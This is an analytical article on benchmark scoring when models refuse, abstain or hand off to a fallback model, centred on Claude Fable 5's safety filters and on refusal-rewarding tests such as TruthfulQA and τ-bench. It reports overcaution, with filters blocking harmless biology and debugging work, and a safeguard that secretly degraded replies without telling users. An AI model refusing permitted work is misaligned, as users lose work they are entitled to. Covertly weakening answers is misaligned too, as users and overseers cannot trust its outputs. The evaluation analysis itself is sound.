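A classifier can also trigger partway through a reply. Bricken, Murag and Grace explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8 can then continue from the text Fable has already written. Later turns may go straight to Opus with no marker in the reply, so they recommend checking the usage record, which lists every model that worked on the reply. Retrying, the usual remedy for a server fault, doesn't help because the same text triggers the same block.

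According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch from Fable to Opus in a separate log event, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's work.

For the first two days, one safeguard was even harder to score. When it detected work on frontier AI development, it weakened Fable's own replies without telling the user. A weakened reply looks like an ordinary wrong answer, so no rule for non-answers could have dealt with it. Anthropic soon apologised and replaced this safeguard with a visible switch to Opus. In the apology, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around and would therefore block more harmless requests for a while.

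### Four scores for one model

Let *f* be the share of tasks that trigger the filter, and *a* Fable's accuracy on the other tasks, which testers call untouched. On the tasks that trigger the filter, let *b* be the accuracy with the fallback model's help, and *m* the accuracy Fable would have had without the filter.

| Treatment | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as failures | (1 − *f*)*a* | How often does Fable give a right answer if there is no fallback? |
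| Blend the two models | (1 − *f*)*a* + *fb* | How often does a customer with the fallback switched on get a right answer? |
| Score untouched tasks only | *a* | How accurate is Fable on the tasks its filter allows? |
| Test without the filter | (1 − *f*)*a* + *fm* | What can the underlying model do? |

The blend is higher than the strict score by *fb*, so a capable fallback can hide many refusals. It is lower than the unfiltered score by *f*(*m* − *b*), which is small if the two models are about equally good at the diverted tasks.

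The testing company Vals AI found that Fable refused many questions about biology and cybersecurity, so it passed those questions to Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the two models' combined score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, as 93.18 percent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting the refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56 percent and Fable's rank from second to 94th.

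The 37.6 points between these scores come from questions that Fable refused and Opus got right, so the filter must have triggered on at least 37.6 percent of the test. If Opus was right as often as Fable, the filter triggered on about 40 percent of the questions, and Fable's accuracy on the rest was about 93 percent. Mythos 5, without the filter, scored 94.1 percent in Anthropic's own test. Three of the four scores are therefore probably within about a point of one another, and the fourth is far lower.

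Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them, so replacing Fable with Opus on about two-fifths of the questions lowered the score only slightly. The blended score is reassuring for a customer with a science question, but it is weak evidence of Fable's own ability.

### Why the average barely moved

Vals AI's overall index, a composite of economically useful tasks, fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent when refusals counted as failures. GPQA Diamond must have had little or no weight in this index, because its 37.6-point drop would lower an equally weighted average of ten tests by 3.8 points. The small change shows that the filter rarely affected the tasks in the index, but it can still matter to people doing other work.

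*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, sent Fable 120 harmless MMLU questions through Claude Code, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safety filter blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security | 0 in each |

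One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. A strict score would be zero for high-school biology and unchanged for mathematics. The overall rate of 36 percent does not apply to MMLU as a whole, because the test deliberately included several subjects close to what the filter targets. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to rank chemistry and medicine reliably, but the difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance.

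Artificial Analysis (2026) included the fallback model's answers in Fable 5's score. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, the highest of any model. Opus 4.8 answered about 8 percent of the tasks in its place, most of them science questions. On GDPval-AA, the company's test of office work, fallbacks occurred on only 2 percent of tasks.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the fallback rate was 9 percent. Fable scored 53 percent with the fallback, more than 7 points above second-place Opus 4.8. Counting the diverted questions as failures could lower Fable's score by up to 9 points, but by only about 4 if Opus got those questions right at its usual rate. Fable would then have stayed ahead, so its top rank here probably did not depend on how the diverted questions were scored.

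### Comparing models on untouched tasks

Agents' Last Exam is a test of long professional tasks. Its evaluators ran Fable in Claude Code, searched the logs for switches to Opus 4.8 and reported separate pass rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable completed alone, 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0 percent overall.

The evaluators also reported that Fable refused about 35 percent of the tasks, which doesn't quite fit these figures. If diverted tasks had produced 35 percent of the results, the combined rate would have been 21.0 percent. A combined rate of 22.0 percent implies a share of about 15 percent, so the 35 percent figure probably measures something else.

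The other models' results help explain why Fable's pass rate dropped from 22.8 percent on untouched tasks to 17.6 percent on diverted ones. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent of the untouched tasks and 24.0 percent overall, so the diverted tasks were not unusually hard for it. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 percent of the untouched tasks, so the likeliest reason for Fable's lower rate on diverted tasks is that a weaker model finished them. Fable trailed GPT-5.5 by one point on the untouched tasks and by two on the full test. Both comparisons are fair because each uses the same tasks for both models. Comparing Fable's score on the untouched tasks with another model's score on the full test would be unfair.

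### Anthropic's own scores and ProgramBench

Anthropic reports blended scores for Fable in its system card. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent, Fable 5 scored 84.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7. In 20.9 percent of Fable's attempts, the filter triggered and Opus did the rest of the task. Anthropic does not give a strict score, which would count those attempts as failures. That score would be between 63.4 percent, if all of those attempts succeeded, and 79.1 percent, if Fable succeeded on all the remaining attempts.

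Averaging the scores of Mythos and Opus, weighted by attempts, would give 86.9 percent, 2.6 points above Fable's actual result. The flagged tasks may have been harder than the others, or Opus may have had trouble taking over half-finished work. The gap could also be due to chance, as the test has only 89 different tasks.

Anthropic's summary table gives scores for both Mythos and Fable on the same tasks for only four tests. The two models' scores differ by half a point or less on three of them, and the fourth is Terminal-Bench. For GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, the table or the text gives only a Mythos score. These figures therefore don't show how much the filter worsens the answers people get when they ask Fable about science.

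ProgramBench is an extreme case. The agent receives a compiled program and must write code that behaves the same way, but Fable's cybersecurity classifiers block this task. Anthropic reports scores of 84 to 93 percent for Mythos, depending on the number of working sessions allowed, and 79 to 88 percent for Opus 4.8, but no separate score for Fable.

Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable refused every ProgramBench task, scored zero and still came first in the benchmark's own ranking. This is unconfirmed, and the article does not explain how a score of zero could rank first. The ranking may have counted Opus 4.8's answers under Fable's name. When *f* is 1, the blended score equals *b*, the fallback's accuracy, and contains no information about the model named in the table. Anthropic made the better choice by leaving the score blank.

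### New filters under the same name

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to both models after learning of a report describing a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and brought Fable back on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

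The effect on scores was large. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, reported Fable's June results in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). It reran its tests after the relaunch and published the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

| Test | June | After the relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, connecting software systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
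| APEX-SWE, debugging from system records | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The overall APEX-SWE score fell by about 10 points to 54.8 percent, and Fable's lead over Opus 4.8 shrank by about half, to 9.5 points. Mercor writes that the relaunched model seems to struggle with diagnosis. But Anthropic had announced a new classifier, not a new model, and had said it would affect tasks including debugging, so it is more likely that Opus 4.8 was doing more of the debugging. The number of diverted tasks in each run would settle this.

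Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent across the company's products. Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology blocked so that it could release the model sooner for other uses. The GPQA score of 55.56 percent was therefore measured under a filter that Anthropic intended to be temporary. By August the fallback model, the other part of the blend, had also changed to the newer Opus 5.

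Changes to a benchmark can look like changes to a filter. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index in June. By the time Opus 5 came out, the index had gone from ten tests to nine, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gave Fable 60 and Opus 5 61. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed them at 62 and 63. Because both models rose by two points, the index probably changed again rather than Fable's filter improving, but Fable's scores alone could not show this.

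### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 launched on September 1, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both the blended and the strict score for several tests, and the number of diverted tasks for two of them. We can calculate the success rates on diverted and non-diverted tasks from these figures.

| Test | Diverted | Refusals as failures | Blend | Untouched only | Diverted only |
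|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 79.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 69.6% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 10.7% | 22.9% | 41.8% | 16.4% |

On Terminal-Bench, 16 of the 23 diverted attempts succeeded, which accounts for the whole six-point gap between the strict score and the blend. On SRE Bench, the untouched score of 41.8 percent is almost four times the strict one. Treating it as Fable's real ability would be risky, because it comes from the quarter of the tasks that the filter allowed. Running Opus 5 alone on those 67 tasks would show whether they were easier than the rest.

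Vals AI's overall index fell from 67.87 to 66.85 percent when diverted tasks counted as failures. The company says the largest drop was 12 points, on SRE Bench, so GPQA Diamond must have lost at most 12 points, compared with 38 in June. The smaller loss is consistent with Anthropic's looser biology filter, although the underlying model had also changed.

Fable 5.1 still refused most professional biology work. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, recorded 10,552 runs with it on the day of its release. The model refused all of the long-horizon tasks and answered only 7 of 100 tasks in TxBench-PP, a drug research benchmark. It nearly always refused work on pathogens but never refused questions about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. LatchBio concluded that Fable 5.1 was quite difficult to compare with Opus 5, because Fable had answered few tasks and those differed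 in difficulty from the rest. It still identified individual tasks on which Fable reasoned better.

The testing software also affected how often Fable refused. On SpatialBench-Verified, another of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 percent of the time in an agent program called Pi and 16.8 percent of the time in Claude Code. Opus 5 had shown the opposite pattern on most of the benchmarks. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. The rates may differ because each program gives the classifiers different text as the work proceeds. A refusal rate applies to a specific combination of model, filter and software, so a tester who changes the software may need to measure it again.

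A task's wording can also affect the result. In its own small coding benchmark, Ruby on Rails (2026) found that Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a repair task written like a security tester's report. Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report.

Fallback rates are hard to compare over time when they are measured in different units. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8 percent of tasks for Fable 5 in June and reported that fallback models wrote about 4 percent of the output tokens for Fable 5.1 in September. These figures do not show that the rate halved, because the number of tokens a fallback model writes depends on the task. It may write few after a blocked multiple-choice question but can write thousands if it takes over early in a long agent task.

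Anthropic kept the same arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The public version has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and approved organisations can use the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5.2. Testers still have to choose which version to score and how to handle blocked requests.

### Which version to score

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for scoring the product as people receive it: "If you get put into Opus 4.8, then that counts." This is hard to dispute as advice to a buyer. Only a small group could use Mythos 5, so its score would have described a model that most customers could not get.

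But the right score for Fable 5 depends on which form of the product people use. In the apps, the fallback is automatic, so the blended score is right. A developer who uses the API without a fallback gets a refusal instead and needs the strict score. Anyone who reports only one score should state which form of the product the tester used.

The argument for testing without the filter is that researchers often want to measure how capable AI models have become, not how cautious one company's filter was that month. On ProgramBench, they can only measure this with the unfiltered model. Unfiltered scores also matter in tests for dangerous abilities, where a refusal is evidence about the safeguards rather than the model's abilities. Some safety tests, however, give credit for refusing and so count a blocked request as a success. The drawback of unfiltered testing is that independent testers could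 not run Mythos 5 without Anthropic's permission, so most of them had to accept its scores without checking them.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects to scores measured either with or without the safety classifiers. A score without them describes a model the public can't use, and a score with them describes a product that Anthropic can change at any time. The second objection is weaker because a tester can run the product again. Mercor found in one new run that Fable had become worse at debugging. A score for the product should therefore include the date of the test.

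Published results also need to include the fallback rate. The LessWrong essay asks for scores for both Mythos and Fable on every test, along with how often the safeguards triggered. If testers also reported accuracy separately for untouched and diverted tasks, readers could calculate the strict, blended and untouched scores themselves. Testers who had kept the usage records could report these figures without extra runs. The unfiltered score would still require access to Mythos.

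## Tests in which a non-answer can earn credit

Counting non-answers as failures protects a test only when success requires an answer, as on a science test, where a blocked question can only lower a model's score. If a test measures how often a model does something wrong, such as a safety test that counts harmful replies, a blocked question can improve the score, and a model that never answers gets a perfect score.

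*KGHaluBench* (2026) compares what models write about people, places and other entities with reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the description 38.8 percent of the time, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0 percent and Gemma's was 58.7 percent. Llama abstained on about 31 percent of the questions and Gemma on about 3 percent. Abstentions don't count as hallucinations, so a model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero. Llama's lower rate helps anyone who would have believed the false descriptions, but it is not evidence that Llama knows more.

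Declining can be the right reply when a question is about something that does not exist. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection research centre Helmholtz HZI, describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names. A model earns three points for each name if it refuses or answers "NA". This scoring is fair to a model that recognises the names as invented, but a model that declines to discuss any species, real or not, would do just as well. Adding real species to the test would distinguish the two. *PhantomBench* (2026) also credits abstention, defining its hallucination rate as the share of questions about non-existent concepts on which a model does not abstain.

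### "No comment" on TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) addresses this problem by giving each answer two marks. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. The second mark therefore records whether the answer is informative.

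| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, a version of GPT-3 | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |

Nearly two-thirds of GPT-3's truthful answers were uninformative. Changing the prompt greatly affected how often its answers were truthful, but not how often they were both truthful and informative. The prompts that made it more truthful therefore seem to have replaced false answers mainly with uninformative ones.

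The second mark also helps explain the benchmark's best-known result, that larger models were less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally more informative, so the small models scored better on truthfulness partly because they said little. But the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where models could not write their own vague replies, so non-answers do not explain the whole result.

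### Hallucination rates from 9 to 31 percent

The 2026 preprint *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* used a grader model to mark 3,950 replies by five models to 790 TruthfulQA questions. The hallucination rate ranged from 8.9 to 31.3 percent, depending on how the researchers treated abstentions, policy refusals and unclear verdicts from the grader.

| What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
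|---|---|
| Only replies that the grader clearly marked as hallucinations | 8.9% |
| Those, plus 77 percent of the unclear ones | 26.1% |
| Those, plus all the unclear ones | 31.3% |

The grader returned an unclear verdict on 22.4 percent of the replies, which is exactly the difference between 8.9 and 31.3. So the whole range appears to come from unclear verdicts, not from abstentions or refusals.

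The middle row is based on a review in which three people read 100 of the unclear replies and found that 77 percent were hallucinations the grader had missed. The resulting 26.1 percent is an estimate, although the preprint calls it the ground truth. If the sample was roughly random, the margin of error is about two points either way. The calculation also assumes that the grader's clear verdicts were right.

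Leaving out the unclear replies would not have helped much. The rate would then be 8.9 / 77.6, or 11.5 percent, less than half the estimate based on human readers. The unclear replies contained far more hallucinations than the rest, so they were not missing at random.

The order of the models changed five times across six combinations of two graders and three scoring rules. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 7.2 to 27.8 percent and Llama 70B's from 9.8 to 43.8 percent. One grader marked 34 percent of Llama's replies unclear but only 12.5 percent of Claude Sonnet's, so a rule that excuses unclear replies helps Llama more. The choice of grader also matters, since the other, Claude, marked only 13.7 percent of all replies unclear.

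### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Some agent tests also reward inaction, even though they count successes rather than errors. In τ-bench, an agent talks with a simulated customer and can edit a database. The scorer compares the final database with the correct one and, in some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for required text. When a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes if the task has no required text.

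Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6 percent of its retail tasks. They cite a GPT-4o agent that passed 35 percent of the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent compares even better on τ-bench's reliability measure, which requires success in every one of several attempts, because its airline score stays at 38 percent while a real agent's score usually falls as the number of attempts rises.

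Several stronger models also scored below 38 percent. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models or settings on 50 public airline tasks with the same agent software. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54 percent, GPT-5 30 percent, o3 20 percent and GPT-4.1 16 percent. These agents may have solved some tasks that required action. But doing nothing would have passed 19 of the 50 tasks, and GPT-5 passed only 15, so it must have failed at least four of those 19. It probably changed records it should have left alone, which a real airline would consider a serious mistake.

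In *WorkBench* (2024), a test of office tasks, 122 of the 690 tasks require no action, for example because the condition for scheduling a meeting is not met. One agent passed 77 percent of these and 2 percent of the others, for an overall score of 16 percent, so roughly nine in ten of its successes were on tasks that required no action. If leaving everything unchanged is enough to pass those 122 tasks, an agent that did nothing would have scored higher, at 17.7 percent.

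Removing the no-action tasks would let an agent grant every refund without losing points. These tasks do test restraint, since even the highest-scoring WorkBench agent passed only 75 percent of them. A better fix is to require evidence that the agent looked up the relevant facts and told the customer the outcome.

*τ²-Bench* (2025), a later version of τ-bench, separately checks the final database, the information the agent gave the customer, the actions it took and goals stated in ordinary language. In Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version for UK AISI's Inspect software, an agent passes an airline task only if it makes all the required tool calls and a grader model finds that it met all the goals. A silent agent now fails any task that requires a lookup or an explanation, but it could still pass one whose only goal is not to cancel the flight.

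*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) adds checks to the original τ-bench, including whether the agent followed the company's policy and whether it described the policy correctly. These checks would help distinguish a proper refusal from silence.

Another repair is to correct or remove faulty tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* describes a cleaned airline set that keeps 26 of the 50 tasks and leaves out those with faulty answers or instructions. This cleaning may not lower the do-nothing score, because a refund task can have a correct answer and still be passable by doing nothing. Sierra, the company behind the test, mentions corrected tasks and tighter criteria in its announcement of the latest version, *𝜏³-Bench*, but doesn't give a do-nothing score, which would show how much of the problem remains.

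A grader model can introduce the same flaw. WebArena tests how well models use websites, and the correct answer to some of its tasks is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the grader accepted an empty reply as correct for these tasks.

### Why a refusal rate is not a safety score

If every request in a safety test is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The essay *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* recommends including harmless requests too. These should resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing any request that contains an alarming word. For example, a test could pair a request to write malware with a question about how to recognise it.

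The table shows four invented models on 100 requests of each kind.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cautious | 97 | 60 | 37 |
| Selective | 92 | 6 | 86 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column alone would rank the four in the order listed. The difference between the two refusal rates identifies blanket refusal, because it is near zero for any model that refuses without regard to content, including one that refuses half of all requests at random.

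But the difference should not replace the two rates, because it treats a harmful reply and a needless refusal as equally bad and ignores how common each kind of request is. Suppose 1 percent of real requests are harmful. In 10,000 requests, the cautious model would give 3 harmful replies and 5,940 needless refusals, while the selective model would give 8 harmful replies and 594 needless refusals. Choosing the cautious model would therefore mean about 1,070 extra needless refusals for each harmful reply prevented. That may be worth it if the harmful replies could help someone make a weapon, but probably not if they would only be rude.

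XSTest and OR-Bench both include harmless and harmful prompts. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that look risky, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts. Across 25 models on OR-Bench, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.878, so many models that looked safer simply refused more prompts of both kinds. Some toxic prompts may have slipped into the harmless set, where a correct refusal would count as an error, but this seems unlikely to explain such a strong correlation.

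Even with harmless requests included, such a test measures a model's safeguards, not its dangerous abilities.

### Garbled and truncated replies in safety tests

A garbled reply to a harmful request is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, but a scorer that looks only for harmful content marks it safe, and one that looks only for refusal phrases counts it as a successful attack. According to the essay, StrongREJECT, a test of attacks on safeguards, found that checking only for refusal phrases overstated how well attacks worked. Its own scorer first checks for a refusal and, if there is none, rates how detailed and believable the harmful content is.

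The first mistake matters most when researchers alter a model to make it safer. If the change damages the model so badly that it writes nonsense, its rate of harmful replies falls. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tests steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. Its grader is told not to count repetitive, incoherent, malformed or truncated text as an abstention merely because it contains words associated with abstaining. Another grader labels harmfulness and refusal separately. A reply can therefore be neither harmful nor a refusal, and a sudden rise in such replies would be a reason to read them.

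Truncation can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 harmful requests, but a token limit cuts off 20 of those answers before the harmful part begins. A scorer would then find harm in only 10 replies, for a rate of 10 percent. If the tester marks the 20 truncated replies as unresolved, the rate is between 10 and 30 percent, and rerunning those requests with a higher token limit would give the true figure.

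### Three replies to score first

Before testing any model, a tester can put three fixed replies through the benchmark.

| Reply to every question | What a good score may reveal | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| An empty reply, with no actions | The software or grader accepts missing text, or the correct final state is the starting state | Require an answer or evidence of work |
| A constant reply, such as "C" or "I don't know" | One option is right too often, or vague replies earn credit | Balance the options, or also report how many questions the model answered |
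| A blanket refusal | The test has no harmless requests, or counts refusals as honest abstentions | Add harmless requests, or score refusals separately |

The replies should go through the same extractor, grader and averaging code as a real model's output, because the flaw may be in any of them. The tester should also check the number of questions scored, since software that drops empty replies may report no score instead of zero. The check takes little compute because the grader is the only model it runs.

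Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents on everyday digital tasks, reports that a trivial agent that gave one fixed, uninformative reply and used no tools passed none of 397 tasks.

A test can give non-answers a score above zero without being defective. *CogArena* (2026), which runs agents through psychology experiments, also scored an agent that pressed random valid keys. This agent averaged 31.3 on the overall scale, partly because it always finished the experiment and so got full marks for completion. An early run had shown that random responses passed four measures too easily, so the researchers tightened two, replaced one and dropped one. Because the random agent's score is published, readers can see how far a real agent is above it.

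Separate scores for tasks that need action and tasks that do not, as in *WorkBench*, are easier to interpret than scores with the baseline subtracted. On the airline tasks, subtracting the baseline would give GPT-5 a score of −8, which hides whatever it did well.

Testing with these three replies would still miss some shortcuts. A few τ-bench tasks require the agent's reply to contain a piece of text from the database, so Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that printed all the data. It passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks, slightly more than the agent that did nothing.

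## Whether models abstain well when the scoring rewards it

Even when the scoring rewards a model for abstaining on questions it is likely to get wrong, the model may abstain on the wrong ones. To abstain well, it has to estimate its chance of being right and abstain when that chance is below the confidence threshold set by the scoring rule. Several experiments from 2026 test whether models do this when the prompt states the rule.

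### Four frontier models told the penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four frontier models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They first asked without mentioning scores, then asked again with the scoring rule stated, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. They expressed each penalty as the equivalent credit for abstaining, so a penalty of 3 became 0.75 points for abstaining.

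They also tried a consistency check. The model answers twice, then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. When the prompt specifies no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the model picks the better of its two answers. The table shows scores per hundred questions without the check and, after the arrow, with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
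|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered plain accuracy by 3 to 13 points when the rule was not stated, so a developer competing on accuracy would have left it out. Once the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, although the small gains at a penalty of zero came from choosing between two answers rather than from abstaining.

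Stating the rule also helped without the check, raising the four net scores by 3 to 20 points at a penalty of 1. But for Gemini and GPT-5, the check alone helped more than the stated rule alone.

In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than they would have scored by never answering. At a penalty of 3, each model was right on fewer than 75 percent of the questions it chose to answer, although the prompt had told it to answer only when its confidence was above that level.

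Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models. When the prompt didn't state the scoring rule, o4-mini got 20.6 percent of questions right and declined 2.6 percent, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and declined 63.2 percent. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined almost no questions and got 21.8 percent right, compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini.

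These figures also show how well GPT-5-mini had chosen which questions to decline. Per hundred questions, it answered about 62 more and got about 6 more right. If its other answers were as good as before, it was right on roughly 9 percent of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43 percent of those it had answered. This is good evidence that a model can abstain sensibly without being told the stakes.

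### Stated confidence and actual decisions

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, with stated penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100, and also asked the models how confident they were. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent sure, but abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose. Stated confidence also barely changed. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

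On Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions to answer or abstain matched what their stated confidence implied only 12 to 62 percent of the time. This measure is also lenient toward overconfident models, because a model that always reports certainty and always answers counts as perfectly consistent.

The researchers then applied the threshold outside the model, keeping an answer only if the stated confidence was high enough. This raised all ten models' scores. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often detect that they may be wrong but answer anyway. The models were also bad at judging their chances of being right on these questions. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 47 to 85 percentage points, and even with the outside threshold all ten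 scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

The two experiments differ in their models, questions and prompts, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Humanity's Last Exam requires long reasoning, and it may be easier for a model to detect a missing fact, such as a date, than a mistake in its own derivation. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by giving the same models both kinds of question under the same stated scoring rule.

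Other evidence suggests that confidence does influence whether models abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and later repeated them with an option to abstain. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, helped cause it. But when the threshold was only 10 percent, GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of the questions. Models can therefore use their confidence and still apply the wrong threshold.

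### Wording and rewards

Moon's own experiments separate a model's response to the threshold from its response to the wording of the prompt. They use 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and state the rule in the same words as Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75 percent, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. A higher threshold should never make a model abstain less, but raising it from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 5.5 points without the added line and by 0.8 points with it.

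The models declined many questions they should have answered. Knowing very little could justify declining nearly everything at any threshold, but it does not explain these results. Moon also had each model assess its own answers and corrected the assessments using questions with known answers. After this correction, 46 percent of the answers passed a 50 percent threshold, and 71 percent of those were right.

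In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it under the rule. The model only had to compare that probability with the threshold, yet changing the threshold barely affected its choice. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points. None of Moon's models had more than 32 billion parameters, so frontier models may well do better.

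Multiple-choice tests show a similar effect. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from each question, so every choice lost points and abstaining was always best. According to Moon's summary, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve abstention by changing only the prompt. Their prompt asks for a confidence level, states the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstains, they make it guess to see whether it withheld mostly errors or also many right answers.

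The table shows how GPT-5 mini responded to different announced point values on PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts. The second column gives the confidence threshold that the point values imply.

| Points for right, wrong, abstaining | Answer only if surer than | Errors held back | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
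| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1, −1, 40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 changed almost nothing, while a larger reward for abstaining had a big effect, so Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward matters far more than the penalty. But the model does not seem to be calculating expected points. When abstaining earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1, it should never answer, yet it still gave 68 percent of its right answers. A large reward may simply make it more cautious.

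The full prompt made abstention more selective than the points alone did. It worked better than a plain confidence threshold applied outside the model for Llama-3-8B, but worse for GPT-5 mini. When each model answered the same share of PopQA questions with either method, Llama was wrong on 51.5 percent of its answers with the prompt and 57.1 percent with the threshold, while GPT-5 mini was wrong on 35.5 percent with the prompt and 32.3 percent with the threshold. Merely telling Llama to say "I don't know" when uncertain made it answer only 0.2 percent of the questions, so a prompt that helps one model can make another abstain on almost every question.

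### Training with confidence targets

If prompting is unreliable, developers can train a model to follow the threshold. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a confidence target in each prompt and subtracted the matching penalty for a wrong answer. The trained model hallucinated about equally often regardless of the target.

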